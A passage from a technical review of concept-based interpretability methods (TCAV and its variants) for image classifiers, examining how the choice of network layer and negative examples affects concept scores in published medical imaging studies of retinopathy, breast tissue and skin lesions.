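- ImageNet, with "stripes" as the concept and animals such as zebras and lions as the classes.
- Comments from Wikipedia discussions, with "insult", "obscene" and "neutral" as concepts for a classifier of toxic text.

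Aslam and colleagues conclude that agreement is mostly above 0.75 from the penultimate layer back to the fourth layer before it. In their image results, agreement exceeds 0.75 in 45 of 60 combinations of network, layer and dataset using SignalCAV, compared with 35 using a support vector machine. For RoBERTa, agreement is perfect at all five layers tested using SignalCAV, and between 0.44 and 0.70 using the support vector machine.

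Eight of those 45 successes are almost guaranteed because they compare the last block of Inception V3 or ResNet-50 with the average pooling that follows it, where difference-of-means scores must agree. Without these eight, 37 of 52 cases exceed 0.75.

### Where the proxy fails

The exceptions are too large to treat as noise around a general rule. These are the SignalCAV agreement scores for two of the networks:

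| Tested layer, counting back from average pooling | Inception V3, CelebA | Inception V3, SCDB | DenseNet-121, CelebA | DenseNet-121, SCDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.200 | 0.935 |
| Second | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.999 | 0.929 |
| Third | 1.000 | 0.784 | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| Fourth | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.529 | 0.923 |
| Fifth | 1.000 | 0.257 | 1.000 | 0.877 |

Agreement is below 0.5 in six of the 60 combinations, including 0.244 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For Inception V3 on SCDB, it falls from 0.784 to 0.237 between two neighbouring tested layers. An agreement of 0.237 corresponds to an average difference of 0.763, which is possible only if more than half of the scores are on opposite sides of 0.5 at the two layers.

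The agreement of 0.200 for DenseNet-121 is at the layer nearest the end of the network, where the proxy should work best. CelebA contributes ten pairs of concept and class, two for hair colour and eight for gender. Aslam and colleagues report that "necktie" scores 1.000 for non-blond hair at both layers. The agreement would be exactly 0.200 if both hair pairs agreed and all eight gender pairs reversed completely between neighbouring layers, but the published average is not enough to confirm this.

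DenseNet's structure may explain this. Each dense layer adds 32 channels to a stack that grows to 1,024, all of which go into average pooling. A CAV computed only on the last layer's 32 channels would miss most of what the penultimate layer contains. This explanation is incomplete, because the dense layer before the last one has an agreement of 0.999.

An analyst with a new network therefore cannot assume that the proxy holds. Checking it requires computing the scores at the earlier layers, which E-TCAV is supposed to avoid. For ImageNet, Aslam and colleagues recommend a support vector machine instead of SignalCAV because it gave higher agreement between layers. Choosing the classifier by agreement is risky, since two layers can give the same wrong score.

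The direct check of the concept direction uses neckties and hair colour. In CelebA, about 99% of blond people wear no necktie, so a network could learn that neckties indicate other hair colours. As expected, SignalCAV gave a score of 1.000 for non-blond hair at all 15 layers tested. But nearly all the people with neckties are men, and blond hair is more common among the women in these photographs, so the CAV could encode maleness and give the same result.

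Combining SignalCAV with the penultimate layer also creates a problem. SignalCAVs vary little between runs, so a concept with a tiny effect can have a positive sign in every run, which gives a mean score of 1, a standard deviation of 0 and a highly significant test result. Reporting the size of the dot product alongside the score would show whether the effect is tiny or large.

E-TCAV thus replaces the analyst's choice of layer with a convention. This makes audits easier to compare, but the auditor would have missed the conflict over the ruler because they would never have examined the earlier layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives one reason to doubt any fixed rule, noting that the best layer depends on the concept and the architecture, and that earlier layers may represent some concepts better.

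*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) proposes a different rule for choosing a layer in language models. These models' layers pass information forward through residual connections, so a concept can remain readable long after the network has formed it. The procedure trains linear classifiers at 25 layers and selects the layer where the concept is forming, provided accuracy there is close to the peak. The result still depends on one layer, but the analyst has a reason for choosing it.

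### Regions instead of directions

In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) question the assumption that a flat boundary can separate examples of a concept from all other examples. Suppose a network groups tigers, lions, cows and zebras into four clusters at the corners of a square. If the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners, no straight line separates them from the lions and cows.

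They replace the linear classifier with a support vector classifier that uses a kernel, a function that measures how close two activations are. It can draw a curved boundary around several clusters, and the area on the concept's side is the concept activation region. The class score is the share of the class's images whose activations fall inside it:

$$\mathrm{TCAR}_{C,k}=\frac{|f_l(X_k)\cap R_C|}{|X_k|},$$

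where $R_C$ is the region at layer $l$. No gradient appears in this formula, and neither does the part of the network after the layer. The score measures how often images of a class show the concept, as that layer represents it. If most melanoma photographs contained a ruler, the score for "ruler" could be high even in a network that ignored rulers.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that, if the kernel depends only on distance, the explanation stays the same under any transformation that preserves all distances between activations. Two layers that differ only by a rotation would therefore give the same scores. Real layers seldom differ only in ways that preserve distances. For example, multiplying one neuron's activation by 10 changes the distances, and a ReLU can map different activations to the same point. A curved boundary may remove disagreements caused by a poor linear fit, but the explanation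 still depends on the layer.

### Following concepts through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class output and passes it backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. The shares at every layer add up to roughly the same total. Concept relevance propagation follows the part of the output that passes through chosen channels, which are grids of numbers that a convolutional layer produces. Schnoor and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of layer-wise relevance propagation, and *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) explains that it treats each channel as a concept.

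Because the totals match, contributions at different layers are in the same units. But each layer has different channels, and an analyst has to work out what each one responds to. Two channels labelled "ruler" at different layers can still make different contributions. The method moves the dependence on the layer from computing the score to labelling the channels.

Some methods describe how concepts at different layers are related, so the analyst does not have to choose one layer as correct. In *FaCT* (2025), the contributions of all concepts at a layer add up to the logit, and the same equation splits a later concept into contributions from earlier ones. In one example, "curve" contributes 2.9% to "wheel". *ConceptFlow* (2025) links concepts in adjacent layers when the network's attention to them is correlated across images. This evidence is weaker, because two concepts that often occur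 in the same images would be correlated even if neither contributed to the other.

*CE-FAM* (2025) criticises methods that use only the layer before the final linear map, because they can miss concepts that appear in earlier layers. It measures a concept's contribution at any layer by masking and recording the change in the class score, but the analyst still has to decide which layers to examine.

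### Fixing the layer during training

A concept bottleneck model still depends on the choice of layer, but the designer makes that choice instead of the auditor. Placing the bottleneck elsewhere could have produced a different network.

The designer also has to choose the concepts in advance. Crabbé and van der Schaar object that this requires knowing which concepts matter before the network has learned the task. For melanoma, a designer might include the seven checklist structures and omit rulers. The bottleneck would then have no neuron for the ruler shortcut, although neurons with other labels might still respond to it.

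*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) extends bottlenecks to several layers of a language model. Each selected layer produces its own summary of the concepts. The classifier averages over these layers with weights it learns separately for each label, so one label can rely mostly on earlier layers and another on later ones. An auditor can inspect both the weights and the concept values. Selecting only one layer gives the original single-layer arrangement.

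### Shares of a layer's variation

*ICON decomposition*, by Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, treats differences between layers as part of the explanation. Their method measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. These shares and an unexplained remainder add up to 1 at every layer.

The calculation first rescales every neuron to the same variance. It then finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of neurons, and divides the explained variation among the original concepts. When two concepts overlap, the one with the larger weight receives the shared part. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 does not change the result because of the rescaling, whereas it reversed a TCAV score in the earlier two-neuron example.

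Rane and colleagues tested the method on synthetic images for which they could calculate the true shares. The error measure runs from 0 for perfect recovery to 1 for complete disagreement. At the two layers before the output, the method's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative at each layer. Part of the error for CAV scores comes from a difference in scale, because they are not shares of variation.

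They also inserted the dark circular edge of a microscope lens into melanoma photographs. They trained one classifier on photographs with this artefact and another on photographs without it. When tested on images with the artefact, both classifiers encoded it in their early layers. The artefact then faded in the classifier trained without it, but remained a large share of what the other classifier encoded up to the output. A method that forced all layers to give the same score would have hidden this difference.

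The same experiments raise further doubts about SignalCAV. Rane and colleagues tested a timestamp that no classifier had seen in training, so its importance should have been zero. It received about 9% of the total importance with SignalCAV and less than 1% with their own method. Several of SignalCAV's developers co-authored the study, so the test is not fully independent, but they had little reason to make their earlier method look bad.

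Affine degeneracy may explain part of that failure. Rane and colleagues measured importance as the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5. They ran these tests at the last two layers, where a single CAV gives even an irrelevant concept the largest possible distance. An analyst who followed E-TCAV's advice to use the penultimate layer would face the same problem.

ICON solves the problem of units, but its shares describe what a layer contains, and they describe the prediction only at the output. Its rule for overlapping concepts can also hide a real shortcut. If rulers mostly appear beside large moles and the network uses both, the rule may give mole size the credit for both. Rane and colleagues recommend reading the shares across several layers, then checking any suspected shortcut with a separate test, such as measuring the network's accuracy on images where the usual correlation is absent.

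## Concept scores in published medical imaging studies

Researchers can check concept scores on Elements against the known class rule. Medical classifiers have no such rule, so researchers compare their scores with clinical criteria instead. In most studies, they count it as confirmation when a sign that doctors associate with a disease gets a high score for that disease.

### Diabetic retinopathy

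Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, and it can cause blindness. In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors grade these photographs by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment.

At grade 4, the relevant signs had high scores and a sign with no diagnostic value had a low one. At grade 1, the scores did not match clinical criteria, because a sign labelled "aneurysms" (HMA) had a relatively high score although it indicates a higher grade. The network also often graded mild disease as moderate, which Kim and colleagues considered consistent with the high score. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

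The score is weaker evidence about the cause of the error than it appears. If the network has one output per grade, shifting its activations towards the aneurysm concept changes a grade 1 prediction to grade 2 only if it raises the grade 2 output by more than the grade 1 output. The grade 1 score alone can't show whether this happens. Lowering the weight of aneurysms for grade 1 alone could even cause more of these errors, because the grade 2 output would then be the higher of the two more often. A better check would compare how sensitive both outputs are to aneurysms on the same grade 1 photographs.

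The negative images also complicate the result. For this study, Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs, which separate one diagnostic sign from the others instead of from random images. The CAV for aneurysms therefore also points away from the other signs. If those signs included laser scars, which suggest severe disease, moving away from them could raise the grade 1 output even if aneurysms had no effect.

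Laser scars also show why agreement with doctors is an imperfect standard. They are evidence that a doctor has already diagnosed and treated advanced disease. A network that relies on them agrees with the clinical criteria, but it is partly detecting that doctor's decision, as a melanoma classifier does when it relies on a ruler in the image.

The account of the retinopathy study doesn't specify the layer, the architecture or the source of the concept images. Without scores from other layers, nobody can tell whether the surprising score at grade 1 would appear there too.

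### Measurements instead of yes-or-no concepts

Many medical signs vary by degree, so sorting images into those with and without the sign discards information. The regression concept vectors that Graziani and colleagues introduced in 2018 keep that information, because each one is the vector $v$ that best predicts a measurement from a layer's activations. Their relevance score, $R^2\times\hat\mu/\hat\sigma$, combines the quality of that fit with the mean and standard deviation of the concept sensitivities. A positive score means that larger measurements raise the output on average. Graziani and colleagues then divide every score by the largest absolute value among the concepts tested, so the scores run from −1 to 1. Each score therefore depends on which other concepts were tested, and adding one very influential concept would shrink all the others.

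Graziani and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on more than 40,000 small patches of lymph node tissue to detect breast cancer, and its accuracy was about 92%. The measurements came from 300 other patches of breast tissue with hand-outlined nuclei. They chose measurements that reflect the Nottingham system, which pathologists use to grade breast cancer and which gives higher grades to larger and more irregular nuclei.

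Two of the six measurements, the elongation of the nuclei and their topology (the Euler number), had poor and unstable fits. The relevance score for the Euler number was close to zero because it includes $R^2$ as a factor. The TCAV score for the Euler number passed the significance test, which is a good reason to take the quality of the fit into account.

Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, gave these scores for the other four:

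| Measurement | TCAV score | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast within nuclei | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Uniformity of texture (angular second moment) | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Similarity of neighbouring pixels (correlation) | 0.01 | −1.00 |

The TCAV and relevance scores for nuclear area point in opposite directions. Only about a third of the patches had a positive sensitivity, so by the TCAV score, larger nuclei mostly lower the output for cancer. The relevance score is slightly positive because a minority of strong positive effects outweighed the rest. Larger nuclei should count towards cancer under the Nottingham system, so a study that reported only the relevance score could claim weak agreement with the guideline, even though the TCAV score conflicts with it.

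Graziani and colleagues accepted two kinds of confirmation in the 2018 study. High contrast within nuclei matched a warning sign in the guideline, and it had the strongest correlation with the network's output, at 0.41. This correlation is not independent of the concept score. If contrast usually accompanies another feature that the network uses, it will correlate with the output, and its vector may also point partly towards that feature.

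The table of scores from 2020 doesn't name a layer, which matters because this relevance score also breaks down at the penultimate layer. Suppose the network's output is a probability $p$ computed from $w\cdot a+b$ with a sigmoid. The sensitivity for an image is then $p(1-p)\,(w\cdot v)$, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation is

$$\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}=\pm\frac{\text{mean of }p(1-p)}{\text{standard deviation of }p(1-p)}.$$

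Apart from its sign, this ratio is the same for every concept, so the scores can differ in size only through $R^2$. They therefore rank concepts by how easily each can be read from the layer rather than by how strongly each affects the prediction. When the output is the logit, $\hat\sigma$ is zero and the score is infinite.

Results from a test on handwritten digits in the 2020 paper come close to this prediction. The network distinguished zeros from ones and had a single hidden layer, which is also its penultimate layer. The fits for area, elongation and perimeter were 0.95, 0.91 and 0.91, so the relevance scores should have magnitudes of 1, 0.96 and 0.96. The published magnitudes are 1, 0.92 and 0.92. The TCAV scores are 0, 1 and 0, as affine degeneracy requires. Graziani and colleagues concluded that TCAV identified only elongation as relevant, but a consistent negative influence would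 give area a score of 0. The scores for breast tissue differ by a factor of ten, far more than the fits do, so they probably come from a layer further from the output.

### How the fit changes from early to late layers

In 2018, Graziani and colleagues concluded that the network learned almost all the concepts in its early layers. The 2020 paper gives a more complicated picture. It compares the original method, which uses every number in a layer, with two that first reduce each channel to its maximum or its average. The values of $R^2$ for nuclear area were:

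| Layer, from input to output | All numbers | Maximum per channel | Average per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| res2a | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| res3a | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| res4a | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| res5a | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

With all the activation values, the first layer already reaches about 70% of the final fit, which supports the earlier conclusion. With averaged activations, however, the network appears to encode nuclear area only near the output. The layer at which a concept "appears" therefore depends on both the network and how the analyst summarises the activations.

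The early values are also less reliable than they look, because the first layer has 64 channels and a regression with 64 inputs and 300 patches can fit some of the variation by chance. A standard correction for this lowers the fit for area with channel maxima from 0.34 to 0.16 and the fit for contrast from 0.24 to 0.04. Graziani and colleagues could not apply the correction to later layers, which have too many channels for 300 patches.

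Their second medical application was retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. An Inception V1 network classified images as normal, intermediate or "plus disease", in which the retina's vessels become wide and twisted. The concepts were six measurements of the vessels' width, curvature and twisting. With channel averages, their fits ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across five layers and, unlike the fits for breast tissue, did not rise steadily towards the output.

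The way the images were prepared may explain the difference. Another network had already traced the vessels, so this one received only their outlines, which show width and curvature directly. The concept images also came only from the normal and plus classes. Any layer that separates these two classes will partly predict a measurement that differs between them, even if it has no further information about that measurement. In earlier work, the researchers had fitted each class separately, which avoids this problem.

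The 2020 paper reports the fits for this network but no relevance scores, so the results show which layers encode vessel width but not whether the diagnosis depends on it.

### Skin lesions

In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), Lucieri, Malik and colleagues applied concept-based explanations to a skin lesion classifier, and believed they were the first to do so. They used a trained Inception v4 from a team that had done well in a 2017 competition. The network sorts lesions into melanoma, naevi (ordinary moles) and seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth).

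The concept images came from 823 lesions in Derm7pt and 200 in PH², a smaller collection with expert labels. The negative sets contained skin lesions without the relevant sign instead of random photographs. This makes the CAV more specific, because it can't succeed merely by distinguishing skin from other subjects. Lucieri and colleagues trained 20 CAVs for each concept and compared their scores with those of 50 CAVs trained on random labels. All the published scores come from one layer, mixed_6h, which is several non-linear blocks before the output.

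The scores for the Derm7pt concepts closely matched dermatology textbooks. Signs that dermatologists associate with melanoma, such as an atypical pigment network or a blue-whitish veil, had a positive influence on the melanoma output and a negative influence on the naevus output. Typical pigment networks and regular dots had the opposite influence. The PH² concepts gave a similar result, although many of their CAVs were barely more accurate than the random baseline. Lucieri and colleagues left out those with accuracy below 55%.

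For further confirmation, they sorted the test images along some of the CAVs and showed the first five and last five. The concept was visible in the first five and largely absent from the last five. This supports the CAV's label, but it isn't evidence that the class output depends on the concept.

The same textbook pattern could have a simpler explanation. Signs of melanoma, such as irregular streaks, are more common in melanomas than in naevi, so a CAV that separates lesions with streaks from lesions without them may partly separate melanomas from naevi. Suppose a layer has one number that is 1 for melanomas and 0 for naevi, and another that is 1 for lesions with streaks and 0 for the rest. If 60% of lesions with streaks and 20% of lesions without them are melanomas, the difference-of-means CAV is $(0.4,\ 1)$.

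Now suppose the melanoma output depends only on the first number, with gradient $(1,0)$, and the naevus output has gradient $(-1,0)$. The concept sensitivities are 0.4 and −0.4 for every image, so the TCAV scores are 1 and 0. Streaks appear to count for melanoma and against naevi, as a dermatologist would expect, although they affect neither output. If both probe sets had the same share of melanomas, the CAV would be $(0,1)$ and both sensitivities would be zero.

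The study's random CAVs can't rule this out, because Lucieri and colleagues trained them on randomly labelled images that excluded melanomas and naevi. Nothing in that training would lead the CAVs to encode the difference between the two diagnoses. A more informative comparison would use a CAV trained on the diagnosis itself, or probe sets with the same mix of diagnoses. The opposite results for melanoma and naevi are also not independent confirmations, because the network is trained to raise one output while lowering the other.

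Seborrhoeic keratosis was a harder case for the clinical check because it is harmless, yet its scores mostly resembled those for melanoma. Lucieri and colleagues cited a study that had found network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas in these growths, and suggested that the neural network might have encoded these features under related concepts. This may be correct, but the concept images contained no seborrhoeic keratoses, so the CAVs were applied to a kind of lesion that had not been used to define them.

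Layer choice adds another uncertainty. Eleven Derm7pt concepts and three classes make 33 concept-class pairs, each with a score. If scores differed substantially between layers for one in seven pairs, as in the ImageNet test, about five of the 33 pairs would be affected. That rate may not hold for skin images, but a study of one layer cannot detect such differences. With a significance threshold of 0.05 and no correction for multiple tests, one or two of the 33 scores would also be expected to pass by chance.

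### MRI and more recent work

Little of the research on explaining medical neural networks uses concept scores. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, found that most studies used attribution methods, which produce a heat map of how much each part of an image contributed to the network's output. They said the main reason was ease of use, since ready-made software can produce heat maps for an existing network.

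Some MRI heat-map studies tested whether the maps changed when the classifier was retrained, which the concept studies above did not do. One group trained the same Alzheimer's classifier several times and compared the average maps. For three methods based on gradients or relevance propagation, the maps differed between runs about a tenth as much as maps made by covering parts of the scan. Concept scores could be tested the same way, by retraining the classifier itself. Lucieri and colleagues used a single trained network, so their scores might have changed with another training run.

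Heat maps also require a choice of layer. According to Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, 2025), the popular method Grad-CAM computes its map at one selected convolutional layer, and the results of a related method, Layer-CAM, depend on which layers the analyst picks.

Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, reviewed about 409 brain-imaging studies from 2017 to 2025. They give concept-based explanations a separate category, which an earlier review of the field had left out. They also observe that neuroimaging researchers often choose an explanation method without considering its limitations.

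For skin lesions, the 2026 papers on *ICON decomposition* and E-TCAV covered more than the single layer that Lucieri and colleagues reported. In the E-TCAV tests on melanoma, Aslam and colleagues judged the scores by agreement between layers rather than agreement with dermatologists. Comparing layers exposes some errors that a clinical check would miss, but a CAV that encodes the diagnosis could pass both tests by giving the same plausible score at every layer.

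Pathologists have also begun to look for alternatives to labelled concept images. One example is *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025), which cites both TCAV and regression concept vectors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes another approach, in which models trained on images and text match regions of tissue to diagnostic terms.

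### How often authors check more than one layer

Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that use CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision. Almost none of the papers included a check on layer consistency, entanglement or the location of concepts. The few checks consisted of training CAVs at several layers.

The review names nine papers that could have benefited from at least one of these checks, including six that could have benefited from a check on consistency between layers. At least five of the nine concern medical images. Three of those five could have benefited from the consistency check: Lucieri and colleagues on skin lesions, Yan and colleagues on skin cancer, and Fürböck and colleagues on breast MRI.

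These counts support the claim that checks were rare, but they don't give a rate. The list includes only papers that could have benefited from such checks, and Nicolson and colleagues don't say how many papers they examined or how many layers each one probed. A paper could also use several layers without comparing their scores.

For example, the 2020 study of breast tissue is on the list for entanglement but not for layer consistency, presumably because it reports results at seven layers. But those results are the fits, which show where the network encodes nuclear area. The study reports relevance scores only once, so it does not test whether the influence of nuclear area changes from layer to layer.

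| Study | Task | Network | Layers | Source of concepts | Accepted confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Diabetic retinopathy | Not named | Not named | Not named | One doctor's opinion, pattern of errors |
| Graziani and colleagues | Cancer in breast lymph nodes | ResNet-101 | Seven for fits, one set of scores | 300 patches with outlined nuclei | Grading guideline, correlation with the output |
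| Graziani and colleagues | Retinopathy of prematurity | Inception V1 | Five for fits, no scores | Vessel measurements in training images | Quality of fit |
| Lucieri and colleagues | Skin lesions | Inception v4 | One, mixed_6h | Derm7pt and PH² | Dermatology literature, sorted images |
| Aslam and colleagues | Melanoma | Inception V3, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | Six near the output | Derm7pt | Agreement between layers |

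### What agreement with clinical knowledge can show

These studies provide some evidence that a score that contradicts clinical knowledge can lead researchers to a real fault in a model. The most useful result in the retinopathy study was the unexpected one, because it gave Kim and colleagues a specific error to investigate.

Agreement with textbooks is weaker evidence, since a CAV that merely encodes the diagnosis will usually agree with them too. A textbook result is therefore likely whether or not the network uses the sign, and should change an auditor's mind very little. It would be more persuasive if the authors had first shown that their procedure gives a different result for a network that ignores the sign.

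Authors also treated expected and unexpected scores differently. They took scores that matched expectations as support for both the network and the method. Kim and colleagues suspected the network when the scores for aneurysms did not match, and Lucieri and colleagues found support in the medical literature when the scores for seborrhoeic keratosis looked odd. Each explanation is reasonable, but a poorly defined CAV or an unlucky choice of layer could have produced either result. Graziani and colleagues had firmer grounds for dismissing two of their measurements, because they could see that the fits were poor without considering whether the scores looked plausible.

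Clinical knowledge describes how doctors diagnose a disease, and a network may reach the same diagnosis in another way. Singh and colleagues consider experts' ratings of explanations useful, but warn that these can favour a method that matches the observer's expectations over one that describes the network accurately. Choosing a layer because its scores look sensible would introduce the same bias. Naming the layer before seeing any scores would prevent this, and publishing the scores from the other layers would let readers see how much the results depended on the choice.

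Lucieri and colleagues hoped that concept scores would increase doctors' confidence in these systems, as did Graziani and colleagues. Neither group tested this, though Graziani and colleagues proposed a user study as future work. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment with heat maps for diabetic retinopathy which suggests that concept scores could either help or hinder doctors. Doctors who saw the network's predictions with heat maps graded more accurately overall, but less accurately for patients without the disease.

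## What carries over from natural images to clinical images

In the published clinical studies, researchers mostly checked whether concept scores looked medically sensible. Nicolson and colleagues also examined the CAVs behind such scores. They started from the skin-cancer study by Yan and colleagues, which used CAVs at a single layer. The images from that study are not public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar case from public data. They also computed TCAV scores, which Yan and colleagues had not.

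### The melanoma re-analysis

Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to recognise melanoma in the ISIC 2019 collection. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images, which means it scored a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen lesion of another kind about 91% of the time.

The clinical concepts came from Derm7pt, in which experts had labelled twelve signs. Ten of these form five opposed pairs, such as regular and irregular streaks, and a lesion with neither sign in a pair is labelled "absent". The researchers also labelled three possible confounders by hand: rulers, dark corners (left by a circular aperture) and dark borders (blacked-out rectangles). These features could influence the network but have no bearing on the diagnosis. Each concept had 70 images, and 30 random seeds for the negative set gave 30 CAVs per concept at each layer.

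| Concept | Negative images | CAV accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, in the ImageNet network | Random | Above 96% |
| Clinical signs | Random | 50–65% |
| Clinical signs | Labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Ruler, dark corners, dark borders | Random | 80–90% |

Guessing would give 50%, so some of the clinical CAVs had learned almost nothing. The figure for stripes is a rough benchmark because it comes from a different network and different images. The confounders are a fairer comparison because they use the same network, layers and number of images as the clinical signs.

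The random negatives cause part of the problem. In his thesis, Nicolson explains that random images work as a negative set only if the concept is rare among them. Few everyday photographs contain stripes, but many photographs of moles contain a pigment network. If a share $q$ of the random images shows the concept, even a perfect detector will flag those images, which are labeled as negatives, so its accuracy on a balanced test set is at most $1-q/2$. This limit is 99% when 2% of the random images contain stripes, but falls to 65% when 70% of them contain a clinical sign.

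Using only "absent" images as negatives removes this limit, provided the labels are right. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points but stayed well below accuracy for the confounders, so contaminated negatives explain only part of the gap.

An accuracy of 60–75% is also too low to show that a CAV detects the sign itself. In the earlier made-up example, 60% of lesions with streaks and 20% of those without were melanomas. A classifier that detected melanoma but not streaks would separate those two groups with 70% accuracy.

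### Why opposite signs looked alike

Nicolson and colleagues expected CAVs for opposed signs to point in opposite directions, or at least to be less alike than CAVs for unrelated signs. With "absent" negatives, they often found the reverse. The thesis gives these cosine similarities at layer 4.1:

| Regular and irregular versions of | Random negatives | "Absent" negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Vascular structures | 0.04 | 0.11 |
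| Pigmentation | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Dots and globules | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Streaks | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pigment network | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| *Repeated CAVs for one concept* | *0.27 to 0.33* | *0.33 to 0.43* |

Two CAVs for the same sign, trained with the same 70 positive images but different negatives, have a similarity of only about 0.4 (last row). The similarity of 0.10 between CAVs for opposite signs is about a quarter of that, so it is not negligible. For six of the ten CAVs, the CAV for the opposite sign was the most similar of all the others.

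The researchers suspect that the shared negative set causes this, and a small calculation shows how it could. Suppose a layer has one activation for whether streaks are present and another for how irregular they are. The mean activations are $(0,0)$ for lesions without streaks, $(2,-1)$ for regular streaks and $(2,1)$ for irregular ones. With "absent" negatives, the difference-of-means CAVs are $(2,-1)$ and $(2,1)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.6 because both mostly encode the presence of streaks. If the negatives are instead an equal mixture of the three groups, their mean is $(4/3,\,0)$, the CAVs become $(2/3,-1)$ and $(2/3,\,1)$, and the similarity falls to −0.38.

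The choice of negatives can also change a score's sign. If the gradient of the melanoma output is $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, the sensitivity to regular streaks is 0.5 against "absent" negatives and −0.17 against the mixture. Both numbers are correct, because regular streaks raise the output compared with having no streaks and lower it compared with the average lesion. A reader can't tell from the label "regular streaks" which comparison the analyst made.

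Using regular streaks as the negatives for irregular ones would cancel the shared part, since $(2,1)-(2,-1)=(0,2)$. The resulting CAV would encode only irregularity in this example, but in real photographs it could still encode the diagnosis.

With random negatives, the CAVs for four of the five irregular signs (pigmentation, dots, streaks and network) resembled one another, with similarities from 0.06 to 0.14. Repeated CAVs for the same sign reached only about 0.3, so some pairs of different signs were nearly half as similar as two CAVs for the same sign. A likely reason is that melanomas tend to show several irregular signs at once, so the four CAVs would partly encode a common direction such as "irregular lesion" or "melanoma". The study does not test this explanation.

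### Why Nicolson and colleagues rejected plausible scores

Many of the clinical scores would have passed the checks used in earlier studies. They agreed across layers with either kind of negative set. Irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the confounders were often not significant. Nicolson and colleagues initially write that these scores offer some evidence that the network works similarly to human experts.

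The researchers then discarded all of the scores. The CAVs trained with random negatives were too inaccurate, and the similarities suggested that those trained with "absent" negatives did not represent their labels. Agreement across layers was not enough to justify keeping the scores, because an earlier experiment with a network trained on red triangles had shown that entangled concepts can score high at several layers.

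The case for rejection is stronger for the random negatives. A CAV that separates irregular streaks from no streaks does contain information about irregular streaks, and a similarity of 0.1 to its opposite is low enough that the two may differ considerably. One could therefore keep those scores and label them more precisely, for example as "irregular streaks compared with none". But that label would not account for the diagnosis that the CAV may also encode.

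Most worryingly, the scores looked much the same whichever negatives the researchers used. CAVs with near-chance accuracy gave the same textbook pattern as more accurate ones, so an auditor who saw only the scores would have had no reason for concern. The similarity is what one would expect if both kinds of CAV partly encode melanoma.

### The confounders and the ruler

Clinical CAVs had the highest norms in the centre, where the lesion is. The CAVs for the confounders were more accurate, and their spatial norms mostly made sense. In the earlier layers tested, the CAVs for dark corners had high norms in the corners. Those for dark borders had high norms only at the top, although a border can appear on any side.

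To correct this, the researchers randomly flipped the probe images horizontally and vertically and retrained the confounder CAVs. Accuracy improved for all three concepts and the scores became significant at more layers, but the norms for dark borders changed little. The network itself seems to encode those borders asymmetrically. The new scores gave weak evidence that dark corners influence the melanoma output, with large standard deviations.

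With better CAVs, the ruler concept's score was still above the null score at layer 3.4 and below it at the later layer 4.2, although the CAVs at the two layers were almost equally accurate.

The later layer may be misnamed. The chart of these scores in Nicolson's thesis covers only layers 3.4, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.1, and the researchers had also left layer 4.2 out of their ImageNet tests because of affine degeneracy. The later layer may therefore be 4.1, in which case affine degeneracy cannot explain the reversal.

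### Skin and everyday photographs in the same pipeline

The melanoma case has no matching experiment on everyday photographs, but the E-TCAV experiments ran the same procedure on both. Aslam and colleagues trained 30 CAVs per concept and reported the average standard deviation of the scores between runs:

| Network | Support vector machine, ISIC | Support vector machine, ImageNet | SignalCAV, ISIC | SignalCAV, ImageNet |
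|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.268 | 0.134 | 0.111 | 0.047 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.314 | 0.127 | 0.229 | 0.079 |
| Inception V3 | 0.251 | 0.120 | 0.123 | 0.040 |

With support vector machines, the spread on skin images is 2 to 2.5 times that on ImageNet. When the spread doubles, an auditor needs four times as many runs for the same precision. With 30 runs per layer in ResNet-50, a gap between two layers would have to exceed about 0.14 on skin images to be distinguishable from noise, compared with 0.07 on ImageNet. SignalCAV reduces the spread on both, but the spread on skin images is still larger by a similar or greater factor.

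The ImageNet tests use only stripes and the ISIC tests use eight clinical signs, which weakens this comparison. A concept with a strong, clear effect gets nearly the same score in every run, so scores may vary less on ImageNet partly because stripes are an easy concept. A fairer test would first match the concepts by CAV accuracy.

Agreement between layers doesn't follow the same pattern. These are the agreement scores with the penultimate layer in ResNet-50:

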